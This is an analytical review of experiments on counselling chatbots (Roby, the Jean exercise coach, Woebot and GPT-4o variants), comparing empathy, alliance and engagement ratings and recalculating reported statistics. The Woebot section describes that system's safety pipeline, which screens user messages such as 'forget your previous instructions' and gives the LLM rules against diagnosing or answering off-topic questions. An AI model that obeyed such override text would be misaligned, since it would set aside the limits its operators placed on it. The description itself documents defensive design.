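f = (gap ÷ 2) ÷ standard deviation = d ÷ 2

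An f of 0.2 is therefore equivalent to a d of 0.4, or about a third of a point on the alliance questionnaire, where the standard deviation was about 0.84.

The 80% chance of detection applies only to an effect of that size. If the true effect were half as large (d = 0.2), the same design would detect it only about 30% of the time. This assumes that people's ratings in the two sessions correlate at 0.5, roughly the value at which 150 participants are enough for the planned test. The correlation was probably higher because the sessions were minutes apart, which would mean that the second set of ratings added less information and the chance of detection was even lower.

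Confidence intervals show what remains possible. With groups of 78 and 75, the standard error of d is roughly √(1/78 + 1/75) = 0.16, so a 95% interval extends about 0.32 in each direction. After the second session, the estimates were:

- empathy: d = 0.10 (−0.22 to 0.41)
- engagement: d = 0.08 (−0.24 to 0.39)
- alliance: d = 0.06 (−0.26 to 0.38)

The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that this MI script raised alliance by much more than a third of a point, or empathy by much more than half a point. It does not rule out a gain of 0.2 standard deviations or a small disadvantage. He and colleagues based their sample size on reviews reporting small to medium effects of MI with human counsellors. A scripted imitation in two short sessions could easily have a smaller effect, which the experiment would probably have missed.

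### MI against confrontation

In the second experiment, He and colleagues analysed data on 229 smokers from the same student pools. Of these, 112 used an MI version of Roby and 117 used a confrontational one. Both versions ran on a newer, retrieval-based system whose language component the team had trained on conversations from the first experiment.

The first session lasted five to seven minutes and covered smoking habits and motivation. When a smoker worried about stained teeth, MI Roby replied with a reflection that began, "You want to look and smell good". Confrontational Roby expressed concern about how much the person smoked and responded with facts if they played down the problem. The second session lasted eight to ten minutes and covered earlier attempts to quit. MI Roby asked which personal strengths had helped and accepted it if the smoker was not ready to try again. Confrontational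 Roby restated the risks, advised the smoker on how to quit and asked for a quit date. If someone who had never tried to quit said that smoking only at parties was not so bad, Confrontational Roby challenged the belief with unsolicited information.

This time smokers noticed the difference, rating MI Roby 3.77 for MI style and confrontational Roby 3.21 (d = 0.91). The other ratings differed too, as the second-session scores from both experiments show. All scores are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

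| Rating | MI (2022) | Neutral (2022) | d | MI (2024) | Confrontational (2024) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 3.43 | 3.37 | 0.08 | 3.40 | 3.14 | 0.35 |
| Alliance | 3.35 | 3.30 | 0.06 | 3.61 | 3.22 | 0.51 |
| Empathy | 3.46 | 3.35 | 0.10 | 3.59 | 2.94 | 0.64 |
| Satisfaction | – | – | – | 3.85 | 3.41 | 0.56 |
| MI style | 3.72 | 3.50 | 0.38 | 3.77 | 3.21 | 0.91 |

To obtain d for alliance in 2024, first combine the two groups' standard deviations, 0.67 and 0.85, weighting each by its group's size:

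√[(111 × 0.67² + 116 × 0.85²) ÷ 227] = 0.77

Dividing the gap of 0.39 by 0.77 gives 0.51. The same calculation gives 0.64 for empathy (0.65 ÷ 1.02), 0.35 for engagement (0.26 ÷ 0.75) and 0.56 for satisfaction (0.44 ÷ 0.79). The 95% intervals extend about 0.26 either way, so even the engagement interval stays just above zero.

A d of 0.64 means that if you picked one smoker at random from each group, the MI user would have given the higher empathy rating about 67% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores. In the first experiment the figure was 53%, close to the 50% expected if the groups did not differ.

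The engagement gap developed differently from the others. After the first session the two groups were almost level, at 3.41 and 3.38. Engagement then held steady among MI users but fell to 3.14 among users of confrontational Roby. The gap grew because people lost interest in being confronted, or perhaps in being told things they already knew, not because MI became more engaging. The empathy gap, by contrast, was already large after the first session (d = 0.58).

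He and colleagues also interviewed 16 participants, eight from each group. Those who had used MI Roby spoke more often of feeling understood, and liked being encouraged to reflect. A few from the confrontational group felt coerced. But confrontational Roby cannot have been very harsh, because one user called it "really friendly and understanding", and another, who had been reluctant to start because she expected to be told to quit, said "it wasn't like that". Interviewees from the confrontational group also more often found the facts useful. The first author conducted the interviews and had helped build the chatbots, which may have discouraged blunt criticism.

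### Alliance and the discriminant analysis

The planned test in the second experiment was a multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA), which compares groups on several outcomes at once. The outcomes were the four ratings of user experience, intention to quit, and self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to resist smoking). The two groups differed clearly overall (F(6, 222) = 5.00, p < 0.001). To see which outcomes contributed to the difference, He and colleagues ran a discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the outcomes that best separates the groups. Each outcome's correlation with that sum is its loading.

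The paper lists loadings of 0.85 for satisfaction, 0.69 for empathy and only 0.23 for alliance. The alliance loading is oddly low, given that the groups differed by half a standard deviation on that outcome. The engagement loading of −0.80 is even odder, because it would mean that the MI group was less engaged.

These numbers are probably not loadings at all. When there are only two groups, an outcome's loading must equal its own d divided by D, the distance between the groups on the weighted sum. The F value gives D:

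D² = 5.00 × (6 × 227 ÷ 222) × (1/112 + 1/117) ≈ 0.54, so D ≈ 0.73

Alliance should therefore load at about 0.51 ÷ 0.73 = 0.69, and engagement at about +0.47. The printed column appears to list the raw weights in the sum instead, because multiplying each number by the standard deviation of its outcome gives almost exactly the standardised weights in the paper's other column. For alliance, 0.23 × 0.77 is 0.18, which matches the printed standardised weight.

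An outcome's weight reflects what it adds once the other outcomes are known. People who feel understood by Roby and are satisfied with it will usually report a good alliance too, so their alliance scores add little information about which version they used. Alliance's low weight is no reason to doubt the group difference. But He and colleagues name engagement, empathy and satisfaction as the outcomes that did most to separate the groups, and the corrected figures put alliance ahead of engagement on that list.

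### Did MI make smokers readier to quit?

In the planned analysis, motivational interviewing (MI) did not outperform confrontation. After the second session, intention to quit averaged 6.26 on the ten-point ladder with MI and 5.91 with confrontation (d = 0.12). Self-efficacy was slightly lower with MI, at 2.74 out of 5 compared with 2.82 (d = −0.09).

An exploratory analysis of change between the two sessions was more favourable to MI. Intention rose more in the MI group than in the confrontational group (0.55 against 0.22, p = 0.007), as did self-efficacy (0.12 against 0.03, p = 0.04).

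Both results can be right. Smokers varied widely in how ready they were to quit, with a standard deviation of 2.85 on the ladder, but most moved little between sessions. The test statistic implies a standard deviation of only about 0.9 for the changes. A gap of a third of a point is therefore easier to detect in the changes than in the final scores.

It was also one of six such analyses, none of them planned. A standard correction for six tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0083. The intention result just meets this threshold, but the self-efficacy result does not. The MI group also began with lower self-efficacy (2.62 compared with 2.79 after the first session), so part of its rise may be regression to the mean. The intention result remains fairly credible evidence that MI moved intentions more than confrontation did, by a third of a step on a ten-step ladder. The study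 did not measure whether participants later smoked less.

A follow-up, *Chatting your way to quitting* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2025), did measure smoking. In it, 102 smokers who wanted to quit took part in a five-week programme with Roby, consisting of an MI session followed by four weekly sessions based on CBT. By the end, 19 reported that they had not smoked since their quit date. They had rated their alliance with Roby no higher than the others had, and their engagement had declined in much the same way. With so few quitters, the study could easily have missed a moderate association, and it counted anyone who dropped out as a smoker. Still, it provides no evidence that a chatbot needs higher ratings to help people quit.

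### Why only the second experiment found a difference

He and colleagues had suggested that the conversations in the first experiment might have been too short for MI to have an effect. The second experiment makes that explanation less likely, at least for perceived empathy, because a clear gap appeared within five to seven minutes. People seem to form a view of a chatbot's manner quickly when the difference is large enough to notice.

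Their other suggestion, that the two scripts had been too similar, has better support. Smokers rated MI Roby about equally MI-like in both experiments (3.72 and 3.77), but they rated the confrontational version less MI-like than the neutral one (3.21 against 3.50). Engagement and empathy show much the same pattern. MI Roby's engagement score stayed almost the same, while the confrontational version scored 0.23 below the neutral one. MI Roby's empathy score rose by 0.13, but the confrontational version scored 0.41 below the neutral one.

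A rough calculation shows that the two experiments need not conflict. In 2024 the empathy gap was about 0.7 times as large as the gap in perceived MI style (0.64 ÷ 0.91), and the alliance gap was about 0.56 times as large. If the same proportions held in the 2022 experiment, where the gap in perceived style was 0.38, MI should have produced a d of about 0.27 for empathy and 0.21 for alliance. Both values lie well within the 2022 confidence intervals. An experiment of that size would have had about an even chance of detecting the empathy effect and a one-in-three chance of detecting the alliance effect. Effects may not scale this way, but a "null" and a "positive" result could easily come from the same response to how MI-like a chatbot seems.

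Alliance fits the pattern less well. Most of its wider gap came from a higher score for MI Roby, which rose from 3.35 to 3.61. The new system might be the reason, but only if it helped the MI version more than the other, since an equal improvement in both would leave the gap unchanged.

A motivational interviewing (MI) chatbot asks open questions and reflects the answers, so misunderstanding a user harms it more than a chatbot that delivers the same facts whatever the user says. Interviewees who lost interest most often blamed technical errors, such as Roby misunderstanding them. He and colleagues also cite research suggesting that inaccurate empathy from a machine may be worse than none. If MI Roby misread more people in 2021, its reflections could have reduced the goodwill they were supposed to build. The second session had also changed, and discussing personal strengths and a quitting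 plan probably gave users more goals and tasks to agree with than listing pros and cons.

But scores also vary between experiments for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The opening session of the five-week programme used an updated version of the 2024 MI conversation, yet its users, who were older on average and often came from outside the university, rated alliance at only 3.26. If a revised version of the same conversation can score 0.35 lower with different people, a rise of 0.26 from 2022 to 2024 may be weak evidence about the software. Random assignment addresses this problem only for comparisons within each experiment.

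Testing a neutral Roby on the newer system would have largely settled how much of the 2024 result was due to MI. If the neutral version had scored close to MI Roby, the result would mainly reflect a dislike of confrontation. If it had scored halfway between the MI and confrontational versions, some of the difference would be due to MI. Without that comparison, the paper's conclusion that "the use of MI can improve user experience" is too broad, because the results show only that MI improved on confrontation.

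He and colleagues had good reasons to compare MI with confrontational counselling. Confrontation is a real method with some evidence behind it, and few studies had compared MI with another counselling style rather than with a booklet or no treatment. The result is useful for a clinic whose counsellors still confront smokers, but a developer is more likely to be deciding whether MI is worth the trouble when a polite, matter-of-fact script would be cheaper. The 2022 experiment is closer to that decision, and it found little benefit from MI. *Chats for change*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation that includes both experiments, suggests that even neutral chatbots may feel supportive because they do not judge. If so, MI adds less to a chatbot than to a human counsellor, whose disapproval a client might reasonably fear.

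Some people may also respond well to being pushed, even if the averages don't show it. Leeuwis and He (2022), in *Hi, I'm Cecil(y) the Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, compared MI and confrontational chatbots, focusing on users' self-efficacy and need for autonomy. The 2024 paper cites earlier evidence that both traits influence how people respond to the two styles, but did not test this in its own sample.

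### Students, credits and good manners

The smokers in both experiments were young and smoked lightly, at around five cigarettes a day. In the first, 88% were aged about 25 or under. In the second, the average age was 21, and the average score on a standard 0-to-10 test of nicotine dependence was 1.17. Quitting might be fairly easy and not very urgent for these people.

It is hard to say which way the use of student samples biases the results. A fifty-year-old who has failed to quit six times may find confrontation more hurtful than a student does, in which case the experiments understate the advantage of MI. But the same person may have heard enough sympathetic reflections and want practical advice. Before the conversations, the students in the 2024 study were at around 5.3 on the ladder, between thinking they should quit and starting to consider how. He et al. suggest that people at this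 stage welcome both encouragement and direct guidance, which might explain why neither style clearly won on intention to quit.

The participants also received course credits, knew that the study was about quitting and answered questions about their motivation before and after using the chatbot, so some of the rise in motivation in all four groups could be politeness towards the researchers. This matters less for comparisons between chatbots, because each person used only one and every group had the same reasons to be polite.

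The content of the questions is a bigger problem for those comparisons, because people may have only reported what they read. For one satisfaction item, people rated how good Roby was at "being a good listener", and MI Roby restated what they said while the other version answered with facts. Part of the gap in empathy and satisfaction may therefore show only that the scripts differed. Intention to quit does not have this problem, and the gap was much smaller there.

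He and colleagues (2024) excluded 33 of the 145 people assigned to motivational interviewing (MI) (23%) and 25 of the 142 assigned to confrontation (18%) because they did not finish. The difference is small enough to be chance. But if the people who dropped out were those who found the chatbot, Roby, tiresome, the scores for both versions are too high, perhaps slightly more so for the MI version.

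### An exercise coach for people over 50

Testing older people with a different health problem would help show how far the preference for a gentler style extends. In *A virtual coach with more or less empathy*, Chauvin, Clavel and colleagues (2023) recruited 48 French adults aged 50 or over (average age 64) who felt they did not exercise enough, and randomly assigned 16 to each of three groups. Two groups talked to Jean, an animated coach with a synthetic voice who looked like an athletic man of 60. The third used a website with the same information.

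Jean followed a dialogue tree, and users mostly answered by choosing among two to five prepared replies. The non-directive Jean summarised what users had said, asked permission before moving on and looked sorry when someone expressed fear. The directive Jean smiled more broadly and made larger gestures. For this version, the designers also removed the buttons for leaving early, replaced requests for consent with phrases such as "here we go", and rewrote the negative answer options as positive ones, so users who doubted that exercise was worthwhile could not say so.

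Users rated the two coaches similarly despite the strong contrast in their design. On the CARE questionnaire, the non-directive coach averaged 3.88 out of 5 for empathy and the directive one 3.70 (d = 0.20). Users found the non-directive coach somewhat more credible but the directive one slightly more benevolent. None of the differences in empathy or trust was significant.

With 16 people per group, however, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about one standard deviation or larger. The 95% interval for empathy runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.9, so it includes both the full effect He and colleagues found in 2024 and a moderate preference for the directive coach. A researcher was also present during each session, in person or by video, which might have made participants more generous in their ratings.

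Chauvin and colleagues suspect that their manipulation was too subtle. The directive version of Jean did not let people express doubts, but each participant met only one version, so someone who saw three cheerful answers would not know that another group could choose a gloomy one. Much of what made Jean directive was therefore missing from the screen, whereas users of the confrontational Roby could read its challenges. Chauvin and colleagues do not report a manipulation check like the one in the Roby experiments, which could have shown whether users felt steered.

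People's confidence that they could overcome obstacles to exercise rose by 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 10 with the non-directive coach and by 0.40 with the directive coach. In their abstract, Chauvin and colleagues credit the non-directive coach with the first gain, which was significant, but the difference between the two gains is about half its standard error. The only significant difference between conditions was in enjoyment-based motivation to exercise, which rose by 0.38 on a seven-point scale with the non-directive coach and fell by 0.16 with the website. Because the study compared many outcomes, this difference could be due to chance. It could also owe as much to Jean's face and voice as to his counselling style.

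## Woebot with and without generated replies

The Roby experiments changed the counselling style but kept the software the same. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) instead gave two groups the same CBT programme and had an LLM write some of Woebot's replies to one of them. Users of the LLM version confirmed far more often that Woebot had understood their problem, but the two groups reported almost the same bond and satisfaction. Most people in both groups believed they had the LLM version.

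The trial ran for two weeks in autumn 2023 and included 160 adults from across the United States who had never used Woebot. Of these, 81 received the generative version and 79 the rules-based one. Participants were 44 years old on average, and nearly three quarters were women. They did not need to have depression or anxiety, and the trial excluded anyone with a suicide plan or a suicide attempt in the past year. Neither the participants nor the study's statistician knew who had which version.

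### What the LLM wrote

Both versions had a reduced set of features. Woebot introduced itself and asked how the user was feeling. If the user felt bad, it asked about the problem, summarised the answer and checked whether the summary was right. It then started an exercise called Thought Challenger, in which users write down a negative thought, look for the distortion in it and rewrite it. If the user felt good, Woebot asked for three things they were grateful for. Users of both versions could type freely, so the trial does not have the mismatch between typing and pressing buttons that complicates the comparison of Aimi with a scripted coach.

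In the rules-based version, software interpreted the user's message and selected a reply from a list, according to Syfrah's *NCT05948670* (2023), a copy of the trial's registry entry. Woebot Health (2024), the company behind the chatbot, explains that when a user described a problem, a classifier assigned it to one or more categories, such as relationships, sleep or money worries, and Woebot then asked whether it had understood correctly.

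In the generative version, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 handled the language tasks in these steps, except in the gratitude journal, which used a smaller model. One user wrote that the day had been stressful and that they were depressed. Woebot replied that it sounded as if "the stress of the day has left you feeling down" and asked if that was right. The user answered, "pretty much". Woebot's reply is close to what MI calls a complex reflection, because it links two things the user had mentioned separately. The sequence of steps stayed the same, which makes the generative version a hybrid agent.

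Campellone and colleagues do not list which lines remained scripted, but their figures suggest that most did, so people in the generative group probably spent most of their time reading text written by a person. The team reviewed all the generated text after the trial and counted 2,207 responses, or about 27 per user. The average user of the generative version had 267 "conversational exchanges" with Woebot over the two weeks, so the LLM wrote roughly one reply for every ten exchanges, or two to three per session. The paper does not define an exchange, and if the count includes each side's messages separately, the LLM's share of Woebot's messages would be nearer a fifth.

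### Checks before and after each generated reply

Users never interacted with the LLM directly. A classifier first looked for signs that the user clearly intended to harm themselves or someone else, or had recently done so. If it flagged a message, Woebot offered the user helplines and did not send the message to the LLM. Another model checked whether the message was on topic. If someone typed gibberish or an instruction such as "forget your previous instructions", Woebot steered them back to the question.

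Messages that passed both checks went to the LLM with a short list of rules. The LLM was not to diagnose, give medical advice, answer off-topic questions or use offensive language, even when repeating the user's own words. Microsoft, which hosted the model, filtered both the request and the reply for harmful content. Woebot's own software then checked the reply's format and looked for banned words before the user saw it.

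Before the trial, testers played 42 invented users and found no violations. Afterwards, two team members read each of the 2,207 generated responses and found none that gave advice, diagnosed, offended or answered an off-topic question. If violations are independent, finding none in this many responses suggests a true rate below about 1 in 700.

A reply could pass this review and still be poor. When a user said only that they were "hungover", Woebot answered that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories". The reviewers classed this reply, and three Spanish replies to a user who had written in Spanish, as undesired behaviour but not as violations. Campellone and colleagues conclude that no safety-related "hallucination" occurred, which is fair under their definition. But the reply included a good time that the user had not mentioned, and someone who tells a mental health app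 that they are hungover may well be worried about their drinking.

There were no serious adverse events and none related to the app. With 81 users over two weeks, that is compatible with a serious problem affecting up to about 4% of users. The classifier flagged at least one message from 20 of the 81 people in the generative group and 13 of the 78 in the rules-based group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The paper prints 2 for the number of people in the generative group with two flagged messages, but only 5 fits the printed percentage and makes the column add up to 81.) The trial shows that the system as a whole handled these users without a recorded incident, but it provides very little evidence about how the LLM would have answered the flagged messages, because the LLM never received them.

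### Bond, satisfaction and use

Campellone and colleagues measured alliance with only the four bond items of the WAI-SR, and satisfaction with the eight-item Client Satisfaction Questionnaire, scored from 8 to 32. They took their engagement figures from the app's records and did not use a questionnaire on engagement or perceived empathy.

The paper gives averages and standard deviations but no tests or confidence intervals, so the last column is calculated from those figures. A positive d means the generative version scored higher. The intervals for the two questionnaires at the end of the trial assume 73 respondents per group, the number who answered the final question about attitudes to AI.

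| Measure | Generative | Rules-based | d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond after 3 days (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.18 (−0.13 to 0.49) |
| Bond after 2 weeks (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.00 (−0.32 to 0.32) |
| Satisfaction after 2 weeks (8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 | −0.08 (−0.41 to 0.24) |
| Days active | 10 | 9 | 0.24 (−0.07 to 0.55) |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 | −0.33 (−0.64 to −0.02) |
| Conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 | −0.35 (−0.66 to −0.04) |

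The final bond scores are close to the 3.84 that Darcy and colleagues found among Woebot users in 2021. The interval around the difference suggests that generated replies probably did not raise or lower bond by much more than a third of a point. This reasonably supports the paper's modest claim that an LLM can be added without harming the relationship, though a small benefit is still possible. With this many people, a difference had to be nearly half a standard deviation for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is about the size of the alliance gap between MI Roby and confrontational Roby.

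Satisfaction was the trial's registered primary outcome. When the company announced the study, the psychologist Linda Michaels told the Institute for Public Accuracy that satisfaction was "a fairly meaningless metric" for judging whether a treatment works. She was right, but the trial was not designed to test treatment. The lack of goal and task items is a bigger limitation for assessing alliance. A chatbot that understands a user's problem more accurately could be expected to improve ratings of "we agree on what I should work on" before ratings of "Woebot appreciates me".

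The app's records show that people with the generative version opened 16% fewer sessions and had 22% fewer exchanges, although the paper says most measures "appeared to be similar". Each difference would just reach the usual threshold for significance if tested alone, but neither would reach it after correction for the six comparisons in the table.

Campellone and colleagues interpret the lower number of exchanges with the generative version as efficiency, since a chatbot that understands people the first time doesn't have to ask again. This can explain only a small part of the difference. Dividing exchanges by sessions gives about 25 per session with the generative version and 27 with the rules-based one, so most of the difference comes from people starting fewer sessions. They may have got what they needed sooner, or been less inclined to come back for a second conversation that day. They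 were active on slightly more days, which counts against a loss of interest.

Use was high in both groups, at nine or ten days out of fourteen. The entry criteria required people to be available and "committed to engage" for the two weeks, so ordinary users would probably have stopped using it sooner.

### Users' verdicts on Woebot's summaries

The only large difference was in what the paper calls "empathic listening and reflection". Two team members reviewed every problem users had described and counted how often users confirmed Woebot's summary. Users confirmed 286 of 292 summaries (98%) in the generative version and 178 of 258 (69%) in the rules-based version.

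The gap of 29 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. Summaries given to the same person are not independent, but even if each user counted only once, the interval would be roughly 18 to 40 points.

The comparison is less clear evidence about empathy, because users judged whether a summary was correct, and a correct summary can still feel cold. The classifier also had a harder task than the LLM. It has to choose a category, and a user who is worried about a sick parent may reject "problems with relationships". An LLM can stay close to the user's own words, which leaves little to reject. People also tend to say yes when asked "Is that right?", and even lukewarm answers like "pretty much" counted as a success. The figures are good evidence that the LLM produced fewer misunderstandings, but they do not measure perceived empathy as the questionnaires in the Roby experiments did.

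### What participants believed

At the end of the trial, 66% of the generative group correctly identified which version they had, compared with 34% of the rules-based group. If participants had to choose between the two versions, these figures are not evidence that they could recognise an LLM, because 66% of the rules-based group also thought their replies were generated. About half of all guesses were right, as would be expected by chance.

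Alison Darcy, Woebot Health's founder and an author of the trial, confirms in a company post, *In Healthcare, Structure and Science is All You Need*, that most participants in each group thought they were in the generative condition. Because the sample was small, the true proportions could still differ by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

Participants may have guessed "generative" for several reasons. The trial took place less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, when new chatbots were widely associated with LLMs, and both versions of Woebot responded to free text. Darcy reports that more than half of the participants had never used ChatGPT, so many of them had nothing to compare Woebot with. Mistakes would not have helped them much to recognise the scripted version, because LLMs make mistakes too. People who use LLMs every day might now find a scripted agent easier to spot.

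The result strengthens the comparison between versions because it means that the blinding worked and that neither group had more reason to be impressed by new technology. But believing that they were talking to an LLM may have raised or lowered people's ratings in both groups. The paper does not compare believers with doubters within each group, which would have given some indication of this effect, although the two kinds of people may differ in other ways. Around two thirds of each group said that they had become more comfortable with AI in mental health care (62% with the generative version and 66% with the rules-based one), so whatever caused this did not depend on generated text.

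### Why better understanding did not raise the ratings

Darcy suggests that the trial may not have used the LLM enough to make a difference. The counts of rejected summaries support this. There were 80 among the 79 users of the rules-based version and 6 among the 81 users of the generative version. The average user of the rules-based version therefore met about one more misunderstanding in two weeks, which would change few people's opinion of a friendly chatbot.

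The reduced set of features also limited the benefit of understanding users better. In the full product, Woebot chose an exercise based on the user's problem. In the trial, everyone who reported a problem went on to the same exercise, Thought Challenger. Darcy expects LLMs to be most useful for matching techniques to people, but the trial could not show this because it offered only one technique.

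Darcy also suggests that people cannot yet tell generated text from scripted text. Participants' guesses are consistent with that, but it does not explain the ratings, because people can prefer one of two chatbots without knowing how either works. Participants also noticed when the quality differed, since they told the rules-based Woebot that it was wrong in nearly a third of cases. They did not conclude that it was following a script, or rate it lower for its mistakes in the questionnaires.

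Darcy seems most attracted to the idea that a good script is enough, as the title of her post implies. In CBT the user examines and rewrites the thought, so in her view success "does not depend on perfect understanding". She also argues that checking a summary with the user is empathic in itself and leaves the user in charge, even if the summary is wrong. This is plausible, since a counsellor who asks "Am I hearing you correctly?" and accepts a correction may well come across better than one who never asks.

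The trial cannot confirm it, though, because both groups had the good script. Showing that the script was responsible would require a comparison with a weaker script or with an LLM that had none. Not everyone finds Woebot's script so good, either. A reporter for Scientific American who told Woebot about a work deadline got "rote, scripted responses" and felt that it answered most concerns in much the same way. Darcy's company had also spent years perfecting its scripts, so it had reason to welcome a finding that they did about as well as an LLM.

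The LLM's small role is the best-supported explanation, and it is compatible with a milder version of Darcy's view. When a script already handles most of a conversation acceptably, replacing a tenth of it leaves little room for improvement. This does not show how agents perform when an LLM writes every reply, or how hybrids perform when an LLM follows a complete expert script.

### Strengths and limits of the comparison

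This comparison isolates the effect of generated replies better than most. Both versions had the same name, character, exercises and input method, and assignment was random and blind, so a difference in ratings would have been fairly easy to attribute to the generated text. The logs also cover two weeks of use rather than a single sitting.

Two weeks is a short time for a relationship to develop, and users may tire of a script's repetitions only later. Campellone and colleagues call the trial exploratory and say they did not choose its sample size to detect differences. All fifteen authors worked for Woebot Health, which paid for the study and keeps the data confidential. Company employees also reviewed the generated replies for safety.

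The paper also omits a secondary outcome listed in the registry entry, satisfaction among people with at least mild symptoms. Darcy writes in her post that symptoms fell equally in both groups, but the paper gives no symptom figures. Because the trial had no untreated group, such a fall would be weak evidence that either version helped. Darcy also describes one key algorithm as "roughly twice" as accurate with the LLM, but the published rates of 98% and 69% make it about 1.4 times as accurate.

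The model's age is the most obvious limit on applying the result today. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in late 2022, and GPT-4 had overtaken it by the time the trial began. A newer model could hardly improve on a 98% acceptance rate for summaries, but it could use what a user said last week, connect it with today's problem and adapt the exercise. The company tested 11 LLMs before settling on its design, but participants used only text-davinci-003 and a smaller related model.

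### What became of Woebot

Woebot Health did not put the generative version on the market. A March 2024 editor's note on Darcy's post states that the company's writers and clinical experts still produced all the text users saw. In October 2024, a Woebot Health booklet for clinicians continued to advertise a "rule-based approach as opposed to Generative AI" and said the app had supported 1.5 million people.

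In April 2025 the company announced that it would retire the app on 30 June, as HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported. The trial appeared in print on 23 May, about five weeks before that date.

Speaking to Aguilar (2025) for *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, Darcy attributed the closure to the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, not to the ratings. These had been a problem even before the company considered generative AI, and the FDA had issued no guidance on testing LLM-based products. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on something new that would not need FDA approval.

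In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee discussed what evidence it would want for a hypothetical prescription LLM chatbot for adults with major depression, according to Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). The committee's recommendations covered testing before approval, monitoring afterwards, labelling and how such a chatbot should fit into clinical care.

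## A scripted chatbot, an unguided LLM and LLMs that follow a script

In the Woebot trial an LLM wrote only about one reply in ten, so the trial could not show how users rate an agent when an LLM writes everything, or whether such an agent benefits from an expert's script. Sun and colleagues examined both questions in two studies of chatbots that encourage physical activity. In Study 1, 43 people each tried four chatbots and found all three LLM versions more empathetic than the scripted one. In Study 2, 21 people used two chatbots over ten days, and alliance was significantly higher with an LLM that followed the full script than with the scripted chatbot. An LLM seems to make people feel better understood with or without a script, but the evidence that a script makes it a better counsellor is weaker.

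### The scripts and the scripted chatbot

The team of fifteen drew on MI and CBT to write 1,876 utterances on 26 topics, each with its own dialogue tree. Some topics are practical, such as staying active in bad weather, and others deal with habits of thought, such as telling oneself "I should exercise every day". The utterances include 501 questions that move the conversation forward and 203 pieces of general advice.

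In the topic on confidence, the chatbot asks how confident the user is, from 0 to 10, of reaching the next day's step goal. If the user answers 7, it asks "why you gave it a 7 but not a 5". MI counsellors phrase the question this way because almost any answer will be an argument for the person's own ability, which is change talk. Asking why the answer was not 10 would invite excuses. The chatbot then asks what would have to change for the user to answer 9. If the user has no idea, it asks whether they want some tips before giving any.

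The scripted chatbot ran on Rasa, an open-source platform for building chatbots. The software matched each message to one meaning from a list of expected meanings, and the dialogue tree then determined the reply.

### Three ways to use GPT-4o

The LLM chatbots in Study 1 all used an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They differed in how much of the script the model was given.

The LLM was "unguided" in the sense that it had no script. It had only a short instruction to act as a psychotherapist and promote healthier behaviour with MI or CBT, along with a topic and its one-line definition. Because the instruction mentioned MI or CBT, the study cannot show what MI adds to an LLM.

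Sun and colleagues made the fine-tuned LLM by training GPT-4o further on pairs of user messages and scripted replies. During a conversation, the model received the same short instruction as the unguided LLM and had to reproduce the script from what it had learned.

The prompted LLM was ordinary GPT-4o with the whole script for the topic in its instructions. At each turn it had to find the branch that fitted the conversation, compare the possible next steps and choose one, without looking further down the script's tree. It could tailor the wording to the user and, if nothing fitted, improvise while staying close to the script. Judging by the published prompt, this search was an instruction to GPT-4o rather than a separate program, so nothing forced the model to stay on the tree, though it usually did. One participant liked that it could answer a question and then "go back to previous talk".

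### How 43 people rated the four chatbots

Each participant used the four chatbots in varying order and rated each one straight afterwards. The session took 30 minutes, or about seven minutes per chatbot, including the questionnaire. Of the 43 participants, 37 were under 35, and people could take part without wanting to be more active.

All ratings are averages on a scale from 1 to 5. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the scripted chatbot (p < 0.05). Engagement here means how absorbing people found the conversation.

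| Rating | Scripted | Unguided LLM | Fine-tuned LLM | Prompted LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 2.53 | 2.99* | 2.94* | 3.07* |
| Engagement | 2.58 | 2.72 | 2.58 | 2.90* |
| Alliance | 3.31 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.58 |
| MI style | 3.13 | 3.13 | 3.31 | 3.74* |
| Motivation to change | 2.86 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.42* |
| Quality of language | 3.66 | 3.76 | 3.60 | 3.95* |
| Relevance | 3.26 | 3.09 | 3.38 | 3.39 |
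| Usability | 3.60 | 3.56 | 3.61 | 3.82 |

Giving the LLM a script made little difference to perceived empathy. The unguided LLM scored 0.46 higher than the scripted chatbot, and the prompted LLM scored only 0.08 higher than the unguided one. Even the best score was close to the middle of the scale, where people neither agree nor disagree that a chatbot understands them. He and colleagues' scripted MI chatbot scored about 3.5 on similar questions, but this doesn't show that it was more empathetic than GPT-4o, because its users talked to it for longer and had no other chatbot to compare it with.

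The MI style scores followed a different pattern, with the scripted chatbot and the unguided LLM scoring the same and the prompted LLM scoring 0.61 higher. The questions were about whether the chatbot had helped people to talk about changing and to feel hopeful about it. This may require both well-chosen questions and replies that respond to the answers, and only the prompted LLM reliably provided both. Participants' comments give this explanation some support. One called the scripted chatbot "more like a good lesson than a conversation", and another complained that the unguided LLM was unclear and that "sometimes I don't know what I should say". The fine-tuned LLM's score of only 3.31 is a problem for the explanation, though, because that model asked most of the scripted questions in fluent language.

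The prompted LLM scored significantly higher than the fine-tuned LLM on engagement, MI style, motivation and language. Sun and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the chatbot less able to adapt when people went off the script. The prompted LLM also had an easier task because it had access to the script at every turn. The result is useful to developers because prompting is also cheaper, but it comes from one attempt at fine-tuning with a fairly small set of dialogues.

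None of the LLM chatbots had a significantly stronger alliance than the scripted one. The prompted LLM came closest, with an estimated advantage of 0.26 (p = 0.10). This implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.57, so a real benefit is quite possible. The six alliance questions resembled those of the D-WAI, and seven minutes gives people little evidence for judging things like whether the chatbot "encourages me to accomplish tasks".

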